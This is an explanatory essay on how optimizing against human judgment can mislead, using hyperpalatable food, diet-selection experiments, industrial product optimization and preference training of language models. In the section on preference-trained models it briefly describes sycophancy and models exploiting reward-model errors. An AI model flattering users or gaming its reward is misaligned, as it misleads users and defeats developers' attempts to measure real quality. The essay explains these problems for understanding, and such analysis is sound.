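# What hyperpalatable food and engineered scarcity cues show about optimizing against human judgment

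## What does it mean to optimize against human judgment?

Optimizing against a judgment means generating many options and keeping those that score highest on it. A *judgment* is a person's rating, choice or feeling about an option, such as how much they like a biscuit, how full they feel after it, whether they approve of an answer, or what they would pay for a room. "Against" is meant as in testing a part against a standard, and implies no ill will. Food manufacturers optimize against taste when they cook many recipes and launch the one that tasters rate best. Online shops do it when they try several versions of a page and keep the one that sells most, and AI companies do it when they adjust a chatbot until people prefer its replies.

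The best-known products of this process are hyperpalatable foods and, in retail, scarcity cues. Hyperpalatable foods meet set thresholds for certain pairings of fat, sugar, carbohydrate and sodium. Scarcity cues are messages that a product is limited in quantity, available for a limited time or in high demand from other buyers. Both raise the question of whether a judgment is still a good guide after someone has searched hard for whatever scores well on it.

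### Judgment, proxy and welfare

People can rarely perceive directly how good something will be for them, so they judge it from *cues*, which are features they can perceive, such as sweetness or a low-stock notice. Their *welfare* is how well off they end up as a result. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. People's judgments become a proxy when a company records them and treats a high average as a sign that customers are well served.

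Proxies seldom match their goals exactly, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons. People have limited time to build a proxy, so it can't include outcomes that come later, and they have limited resources, so it relies on samples and correlations. A journal editor would like to know whether others will replicate a study, but can't find out before accepting it. Food has the same timing problem, because a taster can rate it in seconds but any effect on the taster's heart may take decades.

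Even a perfect record of what people choose may not show what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loved the chips and wants more or hopes the host will move the bowl somewhere else. Most software that online platforms use to model their users relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues drop that assumption and model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and the forward-looking self decides only when the impulsive one does not. The platform in the model observes only how long people stay, and a longer visit can mean either that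 the content holds its value for longer or that the impulsive self is making more of the decisions.

The model stipulates that welfare is what the forward-looking self values. This is open to dispute, since someone who breaks a diet at a wedding has not obviously made a mistake. But researchers have to choose some standard, and in work on food, shopping and AI they mostly use one of four stand-ins for welfare: health, later satisfaction (whether buyers are glad of a purchase afterward), considered preference (what people want on reflection or with better information), and accuracy of belief (whether people end up believing true things). Each of these is also a proxy, and a result about one may not hold for another.

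*Search* means generating options and keeping some of them. It is broader when the options are more numerous and more varied. A host who chooses between chips and salad searches very little. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the party comparison fits less well once the host can engineer chips to maximize how much guests eat, which is closer to what a platform does when it chooses from an immense stock of content. The platform in their model has no profit motive. It wants its users to be happy and treats engagement as evidence that they are, but it can still make them worse off. Other changes to the same content raise both engagement and welfare, so the model gives no reason to condemn optimization in general.

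### Three conditions

The general claim is that optimizing against a judgment can turn a useful judgment into a misleading one. It requires three conditions to hold together:

1. A cue goes with value among ordinary options.
2. Someone can vary the cue apart from the value.
3. Options are kept because the judgment favours them.

Fruit on a tree sweetens as it ripens, so a person who picks by sweetness mostly eats ripe fruit. A confectioner can put the same sugar into a gel that contains no fruit. One such sweet among the apples does little harm, but the substitution starts to matter when the confectioner makes forty gels, has people taste them, manufactures the one they like best, and starts from that one the next year.

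A hotel's last free room works in much the same way. A traveller who finds one room left can reasonably infer that other people wanted to stay there, some of them for good reasons. But the hotel can release its rooms to a booking site one at a time, so that the notice "1 room left" is true of the site but isn't evidence of demand. Suppose the site shows the notice to half its visitors, finds that they book more often, and from then on shows it to everyone. The site keeps the notice because it increases bookings, even if nobody there knows why it works or means to mislead anyone.

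The argument fails if any of the three conditions is missing. If sweetness had never gone with ripeness, the picker's judgment would have had no accuracy to lose. If only ripening could make food sweet, growers who selected for sweetness would deliver ripeness too. And if shops stocked foods at random, very sweet ones would be no more common than the rest. When all three conditions hold, failure is possible but not certain. It is usually called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) relates the law to similar observations in economics, machine learning and ecology.

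### How a preference-trained model is made

A language model is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A preference-trained model is one that developers have adjusted to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps in this adjustment.

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*. Developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. The model can then continue almost any text, including misleading or unsafe text, so developers next fine-tune it on good answers written by people. These answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy.

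Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people are often better at choosing between two responses than at composing one. Developers therefore have the model write several replies to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the best. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president was, one model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa reply. It was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious, and a single comparison does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

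From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score, $r$. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores of two replies A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

In an exercise from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), two replies score 3.0 and 1.2. The gap of 1.8 implies a probability of about 86% that a person prefers the first reply. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. The scores rank replies to a prompt, but no particular score marks a reply as good.

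Bista calls the reward model only a proxy for human preference. Human preference is itself a proxy for welfare. The reward model may mispredict what people would choose, and people may choose replies that do not serve them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or help, is an example of the second problem. A better reward model corrects only the mispredictions.

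Next comes *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become likelier. Left unrestrained, the model may drift into text that exploits the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. They maximize

$$\text{average } r \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

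KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The ideal tuned model's probabilities come from multiplying the starting model's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling so that they sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write the two earlier replies, which scored 3.0 and 1.2, the ideal tuned model writes the higher-scoring one about six times as often as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 66 million times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore turn a mild preference for high scores into an almost exclusive one.

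Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Each response is then scored by how probable it is under the model being trained, relative to its probability under the starting model.

The simplest form of search, *best-of-n*, needs no further training. The developer draws $n$ replies to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A single draw has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of replies the model would write, while a hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one such reply. Liu and colleagues note that a larger $n$ also makes it easier to find replies that score well only because the reward model is mistaken.

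### Who does the judging in 2026

People now supply only part of the feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the replies instead of a person, sometimes following a written list of principles. With verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs code through tests. For open-ended tasks, developers use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one before a program combines the results into a single score.

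Most developers mix these. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Glimmer model using reward models, automatic verifiers and signals of task success together. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes combining fixed rules, learned reward models and AI judges. It also describes adding replies by expert human writers, after the developers observed that optimizing on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Human raters are still used as well, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs it hires crowd workers to do. But the label "human feedback" can cover very little new human work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses it for training against an existing open reward model with no new ratings, so any human judgment behind the scores dates from when someone else built that model.

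The penalty for straying from the reference model is no longer universal. It slows training and may not improve results, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent training recipes that drop it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

Where an automatic check applies, it largely removes human judgment from the scoring. But such checks usually measure a narrow kind of quality, as Liu and colleagues point out, and leave out helpfulness, tone and style. An AI judge assesses more qualities, but when developers use it to approximate human judgment, it is another proxy with its own biases.

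### More texts than anyone can rate

Raters see a tiny part of what a model could write. Sun and van der Schaar express the number of possible texts as the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length. Muse Glimmer has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, which allows $202{,}048^{100}$, or roughly $10^{530}$, different replies of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would still be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sensible replies. A billion comparisons, each between two new replies, would cover about one in 600 billion billion of those replies.

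The reward model therefore has to extrapolate, which can work when new replies resemble old ones, just as a person who has eaten a hundred apples can judge the next one fairly well. But training changes which replies the language model writes. Liu and colleagues explain that the tuned model may come to favour replies that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Good predictions on the old replies do not guarantee good predictions on the new ones, just as experience with apples does not guarantee good judgment of the confectioner's gels. Developers can collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, but doing so is costly.

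## Was taste ever a reliable guide to what to eat?

Eating a hundred apples helps someone judge the next one only if taste was correlated with something useful in the first hundred. The claim that food companies spoiled a working judgment also assumes that taste was once a useful guide. Researchers have tested this assumption for more than a century by letting animals, and in one case infants, choose their own diets and then checking how well they grew.

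### How a flavour becomes a sign of a nutrient

Animals like sweetness before they have learned anything about food, and researchers often treat sweetness as a sign of carbohydrate. Smell may be informative too. Brunstrom and Schatzker (2022), in *Micronutrients and food choice*, point out that tomato plants make the aromas people enjoy from essential nutrients, so a fragrant tomato is probably nourishing. But a review they cite found no link between sweetness and micronutrients (vitamins and minerals) across a broad range of foods. Bland foods such as grains and meat often contained more micronutrients than sweet fruit.

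A food's texture roughly indicates how fast its energy will arrive. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (Oosterlinck and Segers, 2026) reports rates from 2 kilocalories (kcal, the calories on food labels) a minute for iceberg lettuce to more than 230 for whole milk or orange juice. People also eat soft foods faster than hard ones, and eat more of them, whether or not a factory made them.

An animal learns what most other flavours signal only by eating and digesting the food. In *flavour-nutrient learning*, an animal comes to prefer a flavour because nutrients reached its gut or bloodstream afterward. *Modern 'junk food' and minimally-processed 'natural food' cafeteria diets* (Palframan and Myers, 2016) demonstrated this in rats with orange and lemon-lime drinks. One flavour came in a 6.5% glucose solution and the other in 1% glucose plus saccharin, which untrained rats liked just as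 much but which contained far less energy. After two sessions with each drink, the researchers offered both flavours in the low-energy solution, and the rats drank more of the flavour that had come with the extra glucose.

Digestion takes time, so an animal has to link a food's taste to effects it feels later. Garcia (1981) describes giving rats sweet water and later a drug that made them sick. Delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the aversion to the taste.

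Such learning can help rats that lack thiamine (vitamin B1) find a better diet without being able to detect the vitamin. The psychologist Paul Rozin suggested in 1967 that these rats come to dislike the food that made them ill, and that this aversion explains their later choices. The rat abandons its old diet and tries other foods, but it recovers only if one of them contains thiamine.

Zahorik and Maier tested whether rats also come to like a flavour that goes with recovery in *Appetitive conditioning with recovery from thiamine deficiency as the unconditioned stimulus* (1969). They kept 20 rats on a thiamine-deficient diet until they were drinking only half as much as before, then gave most of them water with a new flavour and injected them with thiamine. After four such pairings, these rats drank more of the recovery flavour than of either a novel flavour or the one they had been drinking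 while they fell ill. The preference was just as strong after a week on normal food. The rats had learned correctly what followed the flavour, but the flavours were vanilla, anise and banana extracts that contained no thiamine, so they would not have led the rats to thiamine anywhere else.

Researchers have had trouble producing flavour-nutrient learning reliably in people. One proposed reason is that processed food has confused people, because products that taste similar can differ widely in energy. An earlier study of a British city counted 71 kinds of pepperoni pizza, whose energy content varied threefold. Palframan and Myers tested the idea by giving rats small portions of 96 processed foods over three months, with ordinary chow always available. Other rats got 96 minimally processed foods, or chow alone. At least in rats, the processed food did not prevent learning. All three groups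 later learned to prefer the flavour that came with more energy, although in the first test the preference was strongest in the rats that had eaten only chow.

### Letting rats and infants choose

Tribe's *Choice of Diet by Rats* recounts the best-known case, from 1938, of animals successfully choosing their own diet. Richter, Holt and Barelare gave eight rats separate containers of olive oil, sucrose, cod-liver oil, wheat-germ oil, yeast and four mineral salts. The rats grew as fast as others on a standard laboratory diet, bore litters of normal size and nursed them to weaning. They chose well if growth and reproduction are taken as measures of welfare.

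Tribe's own results, published in 1955, were much worse. He offered 15 young female rats starch, glucose, margarine, yeast, casein (a milk protein), a salt mixture and cod-liver oil. Two starved to death. The other 13 settled on a diet that took 15% of its calories from protein, the same share as in the laboratory's stock feed. But they ate too little during pregnancy and nursing, and only half of their young survived to weaning, compared with 90% among ordinary laboratory rats. Tribe then offered ten newly weaned rats the same foods. Most took less than 2% of their calories from protein, and eight of the ten died within four weeks.

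*Results of the Self-Selection of Diets by Young Children* (Davis, 1939) describes the most famous human experiment. Clara Davis, a Chicago pediatrician, studied 15 infants who were six to eleven months old at the start and had never eaten ordinary solid food. They chose from a list of 33 foods while nurses with spoons sat beside them, under orders not to suggest anything. No two children ate alike. Many had arrived malnourished, but all became healthy, and Davis inferred that some innate mechanism was balancing their diets. In *Do young children instinctively know what to eat?*, Story and Brown (1987) calculated three of the infants' nutrient intakes and found that they were well above the 1980 recommended allowances, except possibly for iron.

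Davis recognized that the infants thrived largely because of the foods on the list. All of them were wholesome, so a child's mistakes were likely to be small and easy to make up for, although a child who ate only meat, fish and eggs would have risked scurvy. The experiment had no comparison group of infants fed meals drawn at random from the same 33 foods, and such infants might have thrived too. Davis had hoped to run a second experiment that included processed foods, which would have been more relevant to modern diets, but it never took place because the Depression ended the funding.

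Galef's *A contrarian view of the wisdom of the body* (1991) reviews the history of such experiments and rejects the idea that animals can generally manage their own nutrition. Galef concludes that well-fed animals do not reliably choose an adequate diet from a cafeteria, and that deficient ones do not reliably pick out the one adequate food among several poor ones. Sodium is an exception, and phosphorus may be another. Galef thinks many researchers accepted the opposite view because theory seemed to require it, and paid too little attention to the data. The learning experiments suggest one reason why choosing from a cafeteria is hard. Zahorik and Maier's rats could link their recovery to a single new flavour, whereas a rat that samples seven foods in a day has little way of telling which one helped.

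### Reliability depends on the menu

These results are hard to reconcile if the reliability of taste is a fixed trait of rats or children. They make more sense if it also depends on which foods are available. Tribe's rats found yeast much tastier than casein, and he thought they would probably have died if casein had been their only source of protein, as rats in another laboratory had. Yeast was also nourishing, so the rats could get protein by choosing it, even though their preference had little to do with protein.

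In a more controlled experiment, reported in *Self-selection and regulation of protein* (1984), adult rats chose between pairs of foods with equal calories. They kept the ratio of protein to carbohydrate in what they ate between 0.20 and 0.43, although the foods allowed anything from 0.07 to 3.60. When the pairs averaged more than 57% carbohydrate, the rats regulated this ratio less well and ate much more carbohydrate. The foods on offer don't fully explain how well rats choose, because Tribe's weanlings did far worse than older rats with the same seven foods. Galef later concluded that the influences on food choice can make it adaptive or maladaptive, depending on the environment in which an animal feeds.

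People began changing their food long before there were food companies. Oosterlinck and Segers point out that humans have long ground, fermented and cooked food, partly to get more energy from it and to make it taste better. They cite an estimate that late Paleolithic diets averaged about 1.35 kcal per gram, excluding drinks, compared with about 1.85 in the United States in 1995. They regard ultra-processed foods, the industrial formulations in the fourth group of the Nova classification, as a continuation of this history, because none of the properties that make them appealing is unique to them. Taste probably didn't stop being a reliable guide to what to eat at any single moment.

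### Do people choose food for its vitamins?

Brunstrom and Schatzker tested whether people still choose food partly for its micronutrients. They showed 45 adults pictures of two pairs of fruits and vegetables at a time and asked which pair they would rather have in a meal. Six foods made 21 possible pairs, and each participant made 210 choices. The researchers scored every pair for its total micronutrients and for *complementarity*, or how much the two foods differed in the nutrients they supplied. People tended to choose pairs that scored higher on both, even after the researchers allowed for energy density (calories per gram).

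With only six foods, one food can dominate such a score. A 100-gram portion of carrots supplied 276% of a day's vitamin A, while no other food in the set supplied more than 9%. So by the published definition, every pair that includes carrots has higher complementarity than any pair without them, and a liking for carrots in mixtures could be mistaken for a liking for complementary nutrients.

A second study answers part of this objection, because it tested 83 people with six different foods and accounted for how much they liked each food and how nutritious they thought it was. Complementarity still predicted choices, though its weight was about a fifth of that of liking. Total micronutrients no longer predicted choices across the full set, but they did when the researchers excluded pairs made of two helpings of the same food.

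The third study used food diaries from a national survey in Britain. Brunstrom and Schatzker took two-part meals that 1,086 people had recorded, such as steak and fries, and shuffled the parts at random within each person's diary. Shuffling lowered complementarity by about 3% on average and more than doubled the number of meals with a large excess of some nutrient, from 105 to 236 by the strictest definition. The real meals were therefore somewhat better combinations than the random ones, but people could choose steak with fries without sensing the vitamins in them. Brunstrom and Schatzker accept that their data don't show how people came to eat these combinations, and that a cuisine may preserve useful ones that earlier generations found by learning or by luck.

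### The 2025 reanalysis

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a 2019 trial in which 20 adults lived on a hospital ward and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks. Staff served portions with twice the energy each person needed, told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked, and weighed the leftovers. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes 1,680 of these meals, excluding drinks and snacks, to examine how much people ate of each food.

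| | Unprocessed diet | Ultra-processed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an average meal | 666 g | 424 g |
| Energy in an average meal | 719 kcal | 830 kcal |
| Energy density of the food eaten | 1.08 kcal/g | 1.96 kcal/g |
| Share of micronutrients from foods under 1 kcal/g | 42% | 5% |
| Blend index of separate lunch foods | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Blend index of whole lunches | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but about 330 fewer calories a day. All 20 participants ate more by weight on that diet. At the energy densities in the table, the ultra-processed meals would have supplied 81% more energy if people had eaten equal weights of both diets, but the actual difference was 15%. Just over half the weight eaten on the unprocessed diet came from foods below 1 kcal per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Participants often took large helpings of these and left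 pasta, steak and potatoes on the plate.

Brunstrom and colleagues offer two explanations. One concerns the mixture of carbohydrate and fat. Earlier experiments had found that people get more reward from foods that combine the two evenly, such as croissants, than from equally caloric foods that are mostly fat or mostly carbohydrate, such as cheese or pretzels. The *blend index* measures how even the mixture is:

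$$\text{blend index} = 1 - |2x - 1|, \qquad x = \frac{\text{energy from carbohydrate}}{\text{energy from carbohydrate} + \text{energy from fat}}$$

Suppose someone eats bread with 200 kcal of carbohydrate and butter with 100 kcal of fat. If we ignore the traces of fat in the bread and carbohydrate in the butter, each food scores 0 alone. Together they give $x = 200/300$, or about 0.67, and an index of $1 - |1.33 - 1|$, also about 0.67. An equal split of calories between carbohydrate and fat would score 1.

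On both diets, whole meals scored higher than individual foods, so participants must have been combining sources of fat with sources of carbohydrate. Meals with a more even mixture also tended to contain more energy. At lunch and dinner, individual ultra-processed foods were closer to an even mixture than foods on the other diet, but at breakfast the two diets hardly differed. Brunstrom and colleagues think people evolved to seek such combinations because they let people take in more energy before feeling full. If so, this preference once helped people get enough food but now leads them to overeat.

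The second explanation, which they call *micronutrient deleveraging*, concerns a trade-off between calories and micronutrients. In the unprocessed meals, the foods richest in energy were generally not the richest in vitamins and minerals, so anyone who wanted enough of both had to eat bulky vegetables and fruit, which left less room for other foods. Carrots and spinach supplied the most vitamin A on this diet, while French toast sticks and pancakes supplied the most on the ultra-processed diet. Manufacturers had fortified some of the energy-rich foods with micronutrients, so a person could get calories and vitamins from the same food. From the late 1940s, pig farmers could likewise add micronutrients to feed instead of supplementing it with low-energy pasture, and the pigs ate more energy and grew faster.

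On this account, fortification differs from the confectioner's gel, whose sweetness no longer goes with fruit. The vitamins in a fortified pancake are real, and both diets probably met most micronutrient needs. A preference for nutritious food could therefore be as accurate as ever about vitamins and still lead people to eat more calories, because it had limited calories only as a side effect. Whether this is a failure depends on the measure of welfare. A pig farmer wants faster growth, whereas researchers worried about obesity prefer the lower intake.

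### How strong is the evidence for nutritional wisdom?

In earlier laboratory work, by contrast, people ate roughly the same weight of a food when researchers changed its energy density, so their calorie intake rose with the density. Brunstrom and colleagues argue that people who were truly insensitive to density would have eaten similar weights on the two diets. The findings may be compatible, because diners have no cue to the difference between two versions of a dish that look and taste alike, but anyone can tell spinach from pasta. The University of Bristol's *Nutritional Intelligence* page also describes work by Flynn and colleagues (2022), who found in both a small controlled trial and national survey data that the calories in a meal rose with energy density only up to a point. Beyond that point, people ate smaller meals.

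The evidence that people seek out micronutrients is weaker than the evidence that they are somewhat sensitive to calories. Participants on the unprocessed diet ate 99% of their blueberries but only 25% of the side salad, and a liking for sweet fruit explains this at least as well as a search for vitamins does. Galef's criticism also applies, because the participants were well-fed adults with no obvious deficiency to correct.

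Brunstrom and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the blend index and the share of energy from low-density foods accounted for about 88% of the 330-kcal gap. But participants chose their own mixtures and vegetables, so we can't conclude from the model that these choices caused them to eat less. The two diets also differed in many other ways, and the data came from a trial designed to answer another question. The researchers say that their hypotheses need confirmation and that the findings are not direct evidence about mechanisms. One of them, Schatzker, earns royalties from books on dietary behaviour.

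A supplement trial could test micronutrient deleveraging more directly. The 2026 paper *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* raises the possibility that supplements interfere with healthful food choices. Researchers could give everyone the same unprocessed meals and randomly assign half of them to take a vitamin and mineral pill. If micronutrient deleveraging is real, the people taking the pill should gradually eat fewer vegetables and more calories. If both groups eat the same, liking, bulk or habit would better explain the vegetables eaten on the ward.

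## How do food companies search for products people want, and what have they found?

Food companies decide which foods to offer, as the staff did on the hospital ward. Since at least the early 1980s, some companies have used statistics to find the recipes people like best.

### From trial recipes to a peak

The industry calls the procedure *product optimization*. It has four basic steps:

1. Developers pick a few ingredients to vary and prepare recipes that differ enough to separate the effect of each ingredient.
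2. Ordinary consumers taste the recipes and score how much they like them.
3. Analysts fit an equation that predicts liking from the ingredients. Its graph, called a *response surface*, is like a hill whose height at any point is the predicted liking for that recipe, including recipes that nobody has made.
4. Developers make the recipe at the top of the hill and check that people like it as much as the equation predicts.

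The equation can be quite simple. *Development and Optimization of Peanut-Based Beverages*, an academic study of a drink for Malawian consumers, mixed two components in different proportions and fitted

$$\text{liking} = 5.81A + 5.60B + 7.76AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the shares of the two components and add up to 1. The equation predicts a score of 5.81 for a drink made only from the first component, 5.60 for one made only from the second, and about 7.65 for an equal mixture. The last term accounts for the extra liking that comes from combining them. The researchers' software put the best mixture at 60% of the first component and 40% of the second. The printed equation peaks nearer 51%, but the two mixtures differ by less than a tenth of a point in predicted liking, because the hill is nearly flat at the top.

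Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who became a consultant to food companies, did much to spread this method. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) traces his work back to a U.S. Army laboratory that was studying why soldiers left their rations half-eaten. Soldiers liked strongly flavoured dishes such as turkey tetrazzini but soon tired of them. They could eat a great deal of white bread, though it never excited them. The decline in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it is called *sensory-specific satiety*.

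Moskowitz also studied the *bliss point*, the level of an ingredient at which people like a product most. As a sauce or soda gets sweeter, people like it more up to some middle level and less after that, so a company that maximizes liking would stop adding sugar at that level. Moss describes research by Dwight Riskey, who later joined the snack maker Frito-Lay, showing that the bliss point depends on what else a person is eating and changes with age. Riskey's team also found that people who avoided salty food for long enough came to prefer less salt. Food companies may therefore be changing the tastes they test their next products against.

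### Dr Pepper and Prego

In 2004 the drinks company Cadbury Schweppes hired Moskowitz after consumers rejected Red Fusion, its first Dr Pepper spinoff other than a diet version. The company wanted to add cherry and vanilla to the usual taste, so Moskowitz's team varied the cherry flavouring, the vanilla flavouring and the sweet Dr Pepper syrup. They prepared 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, and ran 3,904 tastings in four cities, an average of 64 per formula. Tasters rested for five minutes between sips and scored each sample on how much they liked it, how strong it tasted and how likely they would be to buy it. The resulting soda, Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper, sold better than Cadbury had expected.

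People liked Dr Pepper about equally across a range of syrup amounts, so the company could use 1.69 milliliters instead of 2. Moskowitz's colleague Michele Reisner told Moss that this would save millions of dollars. When people like several recipes equally, a company can choose among them on other grounds. The attraction here was cost, but a company could also choose the recipe with the least sugar.

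All 61 formulas were versions of one drink, so the search was large but not very varied. Moskowitz tested a wider range for Prego, Campbell's spaghetti sauce. According to the writer Malcolm Gladwell, whom Moss quotes, the data showed that Americans fell into three groups, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. In the early 1980s supermarkets sold no extra-chunky sauce, and Prego did very well when it introduced one. Averaging everyone's scores might have hidden this opportunity, because the sauce with the highest average score can be one that none of the groups particularly likes.

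People who wanted chunky sauce were better off by one reasonable standard, since they could now buy it. The effect on their health is less clear. Moss points out that half a cup of Prego Traditional had more than two teaspoons of sugar and a third of the daily sodium recommended for most American adults. But these figures don't show that optimization made anyone's diet worse, because that depends on what people put on their spaghetti before.

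### When people ask for one coffee and like another

A company could skip the search and ask people to describe their ideal product. In 2015, *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* compared the two approaches using coffee-flavoured milk. The researchers varied the coffee extract, milk, sugar and water in 20 formulas, and 388 people tasted four each. Everyone scored how much they liked the drinks. Some also rated how far each drink was from their ideal in sweetness, thickness, milk flavour and coffee flavour, or marked these qualities as too weak, too strong or just about right.

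The formula closest to what people said they wanted had more coffee and less milk and sugar than the formula they were predicted to like most. When the researchers made both drinks and had people compare them, people preferred the sweeter, milkier one. The researchers concluded that consumers sincerely believe they want "dark, rich, hearty" coffee but are wrong.

Calling the drinkers wrong assumes that what they like while tasting is what they really want. Someone who asks for less sugar may be thinking about their health, or about how the drink would taste every morning for a year. If welfare depends on what people prefer after reflection, their stated ideal could be the better guide, and a choice between two samples can't show whether it is. People's criticisms of a drink are still related to how much they like it. *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* found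 a correlation of −0.45 between liking and how far a coffee's strength of flavour was from "just about right". That relationship is only moderate, so people could often enjoy coffees they have just criticized.

### Selection continues in the shop

Manufacturers continue the search after a product goes on sale by keeping what sells and dropping what doesn't. In the mid-1980s Frito-Lay launched a cheese-topped cracker, a filled shell and a granola snack, and lost $52 million when all three failed. Moss recounts that the company then relied on *line extensions*, variations on a product that already sells, such as its 21 varieties of Cheetos. A company that makes line extensions searches near its previous successes, like the confectioner who begins each year with last year's favourite gel.

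Lunchables, Oscar Mayer's trays of meat, cheese and crackers, are an example of how this search can change a product over time. The trays earned $218 million in their first 12 months. The company next added a dessert, then a candy bar and a sugary drink. A later line called Maxed Out contained as much as nine grams of saturated fat, nearly a child's recommended daily maximum, and 13 teaspoons of sugar. A low-fat version tasted worse and sold poorly, so the company soon withdrew it.

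Buying a food is a different judgment from liking it, and sales also depend on several other things. Bob Drane, who led the team behind Lunchables, began by asking mothers about lunch, and they talked mostly about how little time they had in the morning. The company also had to consider shelf life and cost. Drane tried fresh carrots early on but gave up because they wouldn't last through weeks of storage and transport. The team considered "cheese food", which did worse than processed cheese in taste tests but would have saved two cents a tray. Products survived if the company could make, store and ship them at a profit and they sold well enough.

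Geoffrey Bible, a former chief executive of Philip Morris, which then owned Oscar Mayer, told Moss that if the company reduced the sugar and salt, customers would buy less and a competitor would take its market share. Managers who have doubts about what they are selling can still lose business if they stop letting sales guide their products. But companies can resist this pressure to some extent. By 2011 Kraft, which had merged with Oscar Mayer, had dropped Maxed Out amid criticism and said it had cut salt, sugar and fat across the Lunchables range by about 10%. Moss draws on more than 300 interviews and many internal documents, but he chose the cases to show how companies get people hooked, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection makes food less healthy.

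Launching a food is slower and more expensive than testing two versions of a web page, which an online shop can do with its visitors in days. Food companies are now trying to speed up the stages before launch.

### AI and a wider range of recipes

Conventional food development explores only a fraction of possible recipes, according to Tac and Kuhl (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation*. Artificial intelligence makes it easy to propose more. Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, trained a model on 2,216 human burger recipes that used 146 ingredients in total, then had it generate a million new ones. They scored every recipe for nutrition, environmental impact and palatability. A computer can't taste, so they based the palatability score on how common a combination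 of ingredients was in human recipes.

They then served a few of the burgers to 101 people in a restaurant and compared them with a McDonald's Big Mac. On a seven-point scale, one of the two burgers they called "delicious" scored 5.7 for overall liking, against 5.3 for the Big Mac. A bean burger they picked for nutrition scored only 3.8, and about half the tasters called it dry. Its Healthy Eating Index, which measures how well food fits dietary guidelines, was 63, compared with 34 for the Big Mac.

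One bean burger's poor taste doesn't prove that nutritious food has to taste bad. In a follow-up study, *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) used their model to choose the ingredients for six burgers, and a chef adjusted the quantities. The plant-based mushroom burger scored 5.3, the same as the Big Mac, with less than a third of its estimated environmental impact. The other five scored 4.6 or lower. The Big Mac's score came from the earlier survey, so the new group did not compare the two directly. The study also did not establish that the mushroom burger was more nutritious.

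Other researchers use AI to decide which recipe to taste next. Moskowitz's team could choose its 61 formulas in advance, whereas a *Bayesian optimization* algorithm uses the results so far to propose each new batch. *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?*, from the Institute of Food Technologists, describes a test with plant-based yogurt. An AI agent selected seven ingredients, and the algorithm proposed three recipes at a time. A panel rated each batch, and after ten rounds the best recipe was within 1% of the target for qualities such as creaminess and tanginess. A food scientist given the same amount of time, 40 hours, got within 15%. This was a single comparison, and the presenter, Soham Patnaik, said he wanted more trials before generalizing. FoodBev Media's *AI-powered research improves sensory performance of plant-based dairy products* reports that the system raised sensory performance by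 29% for the yogurt and 26% for a cottage cheese.

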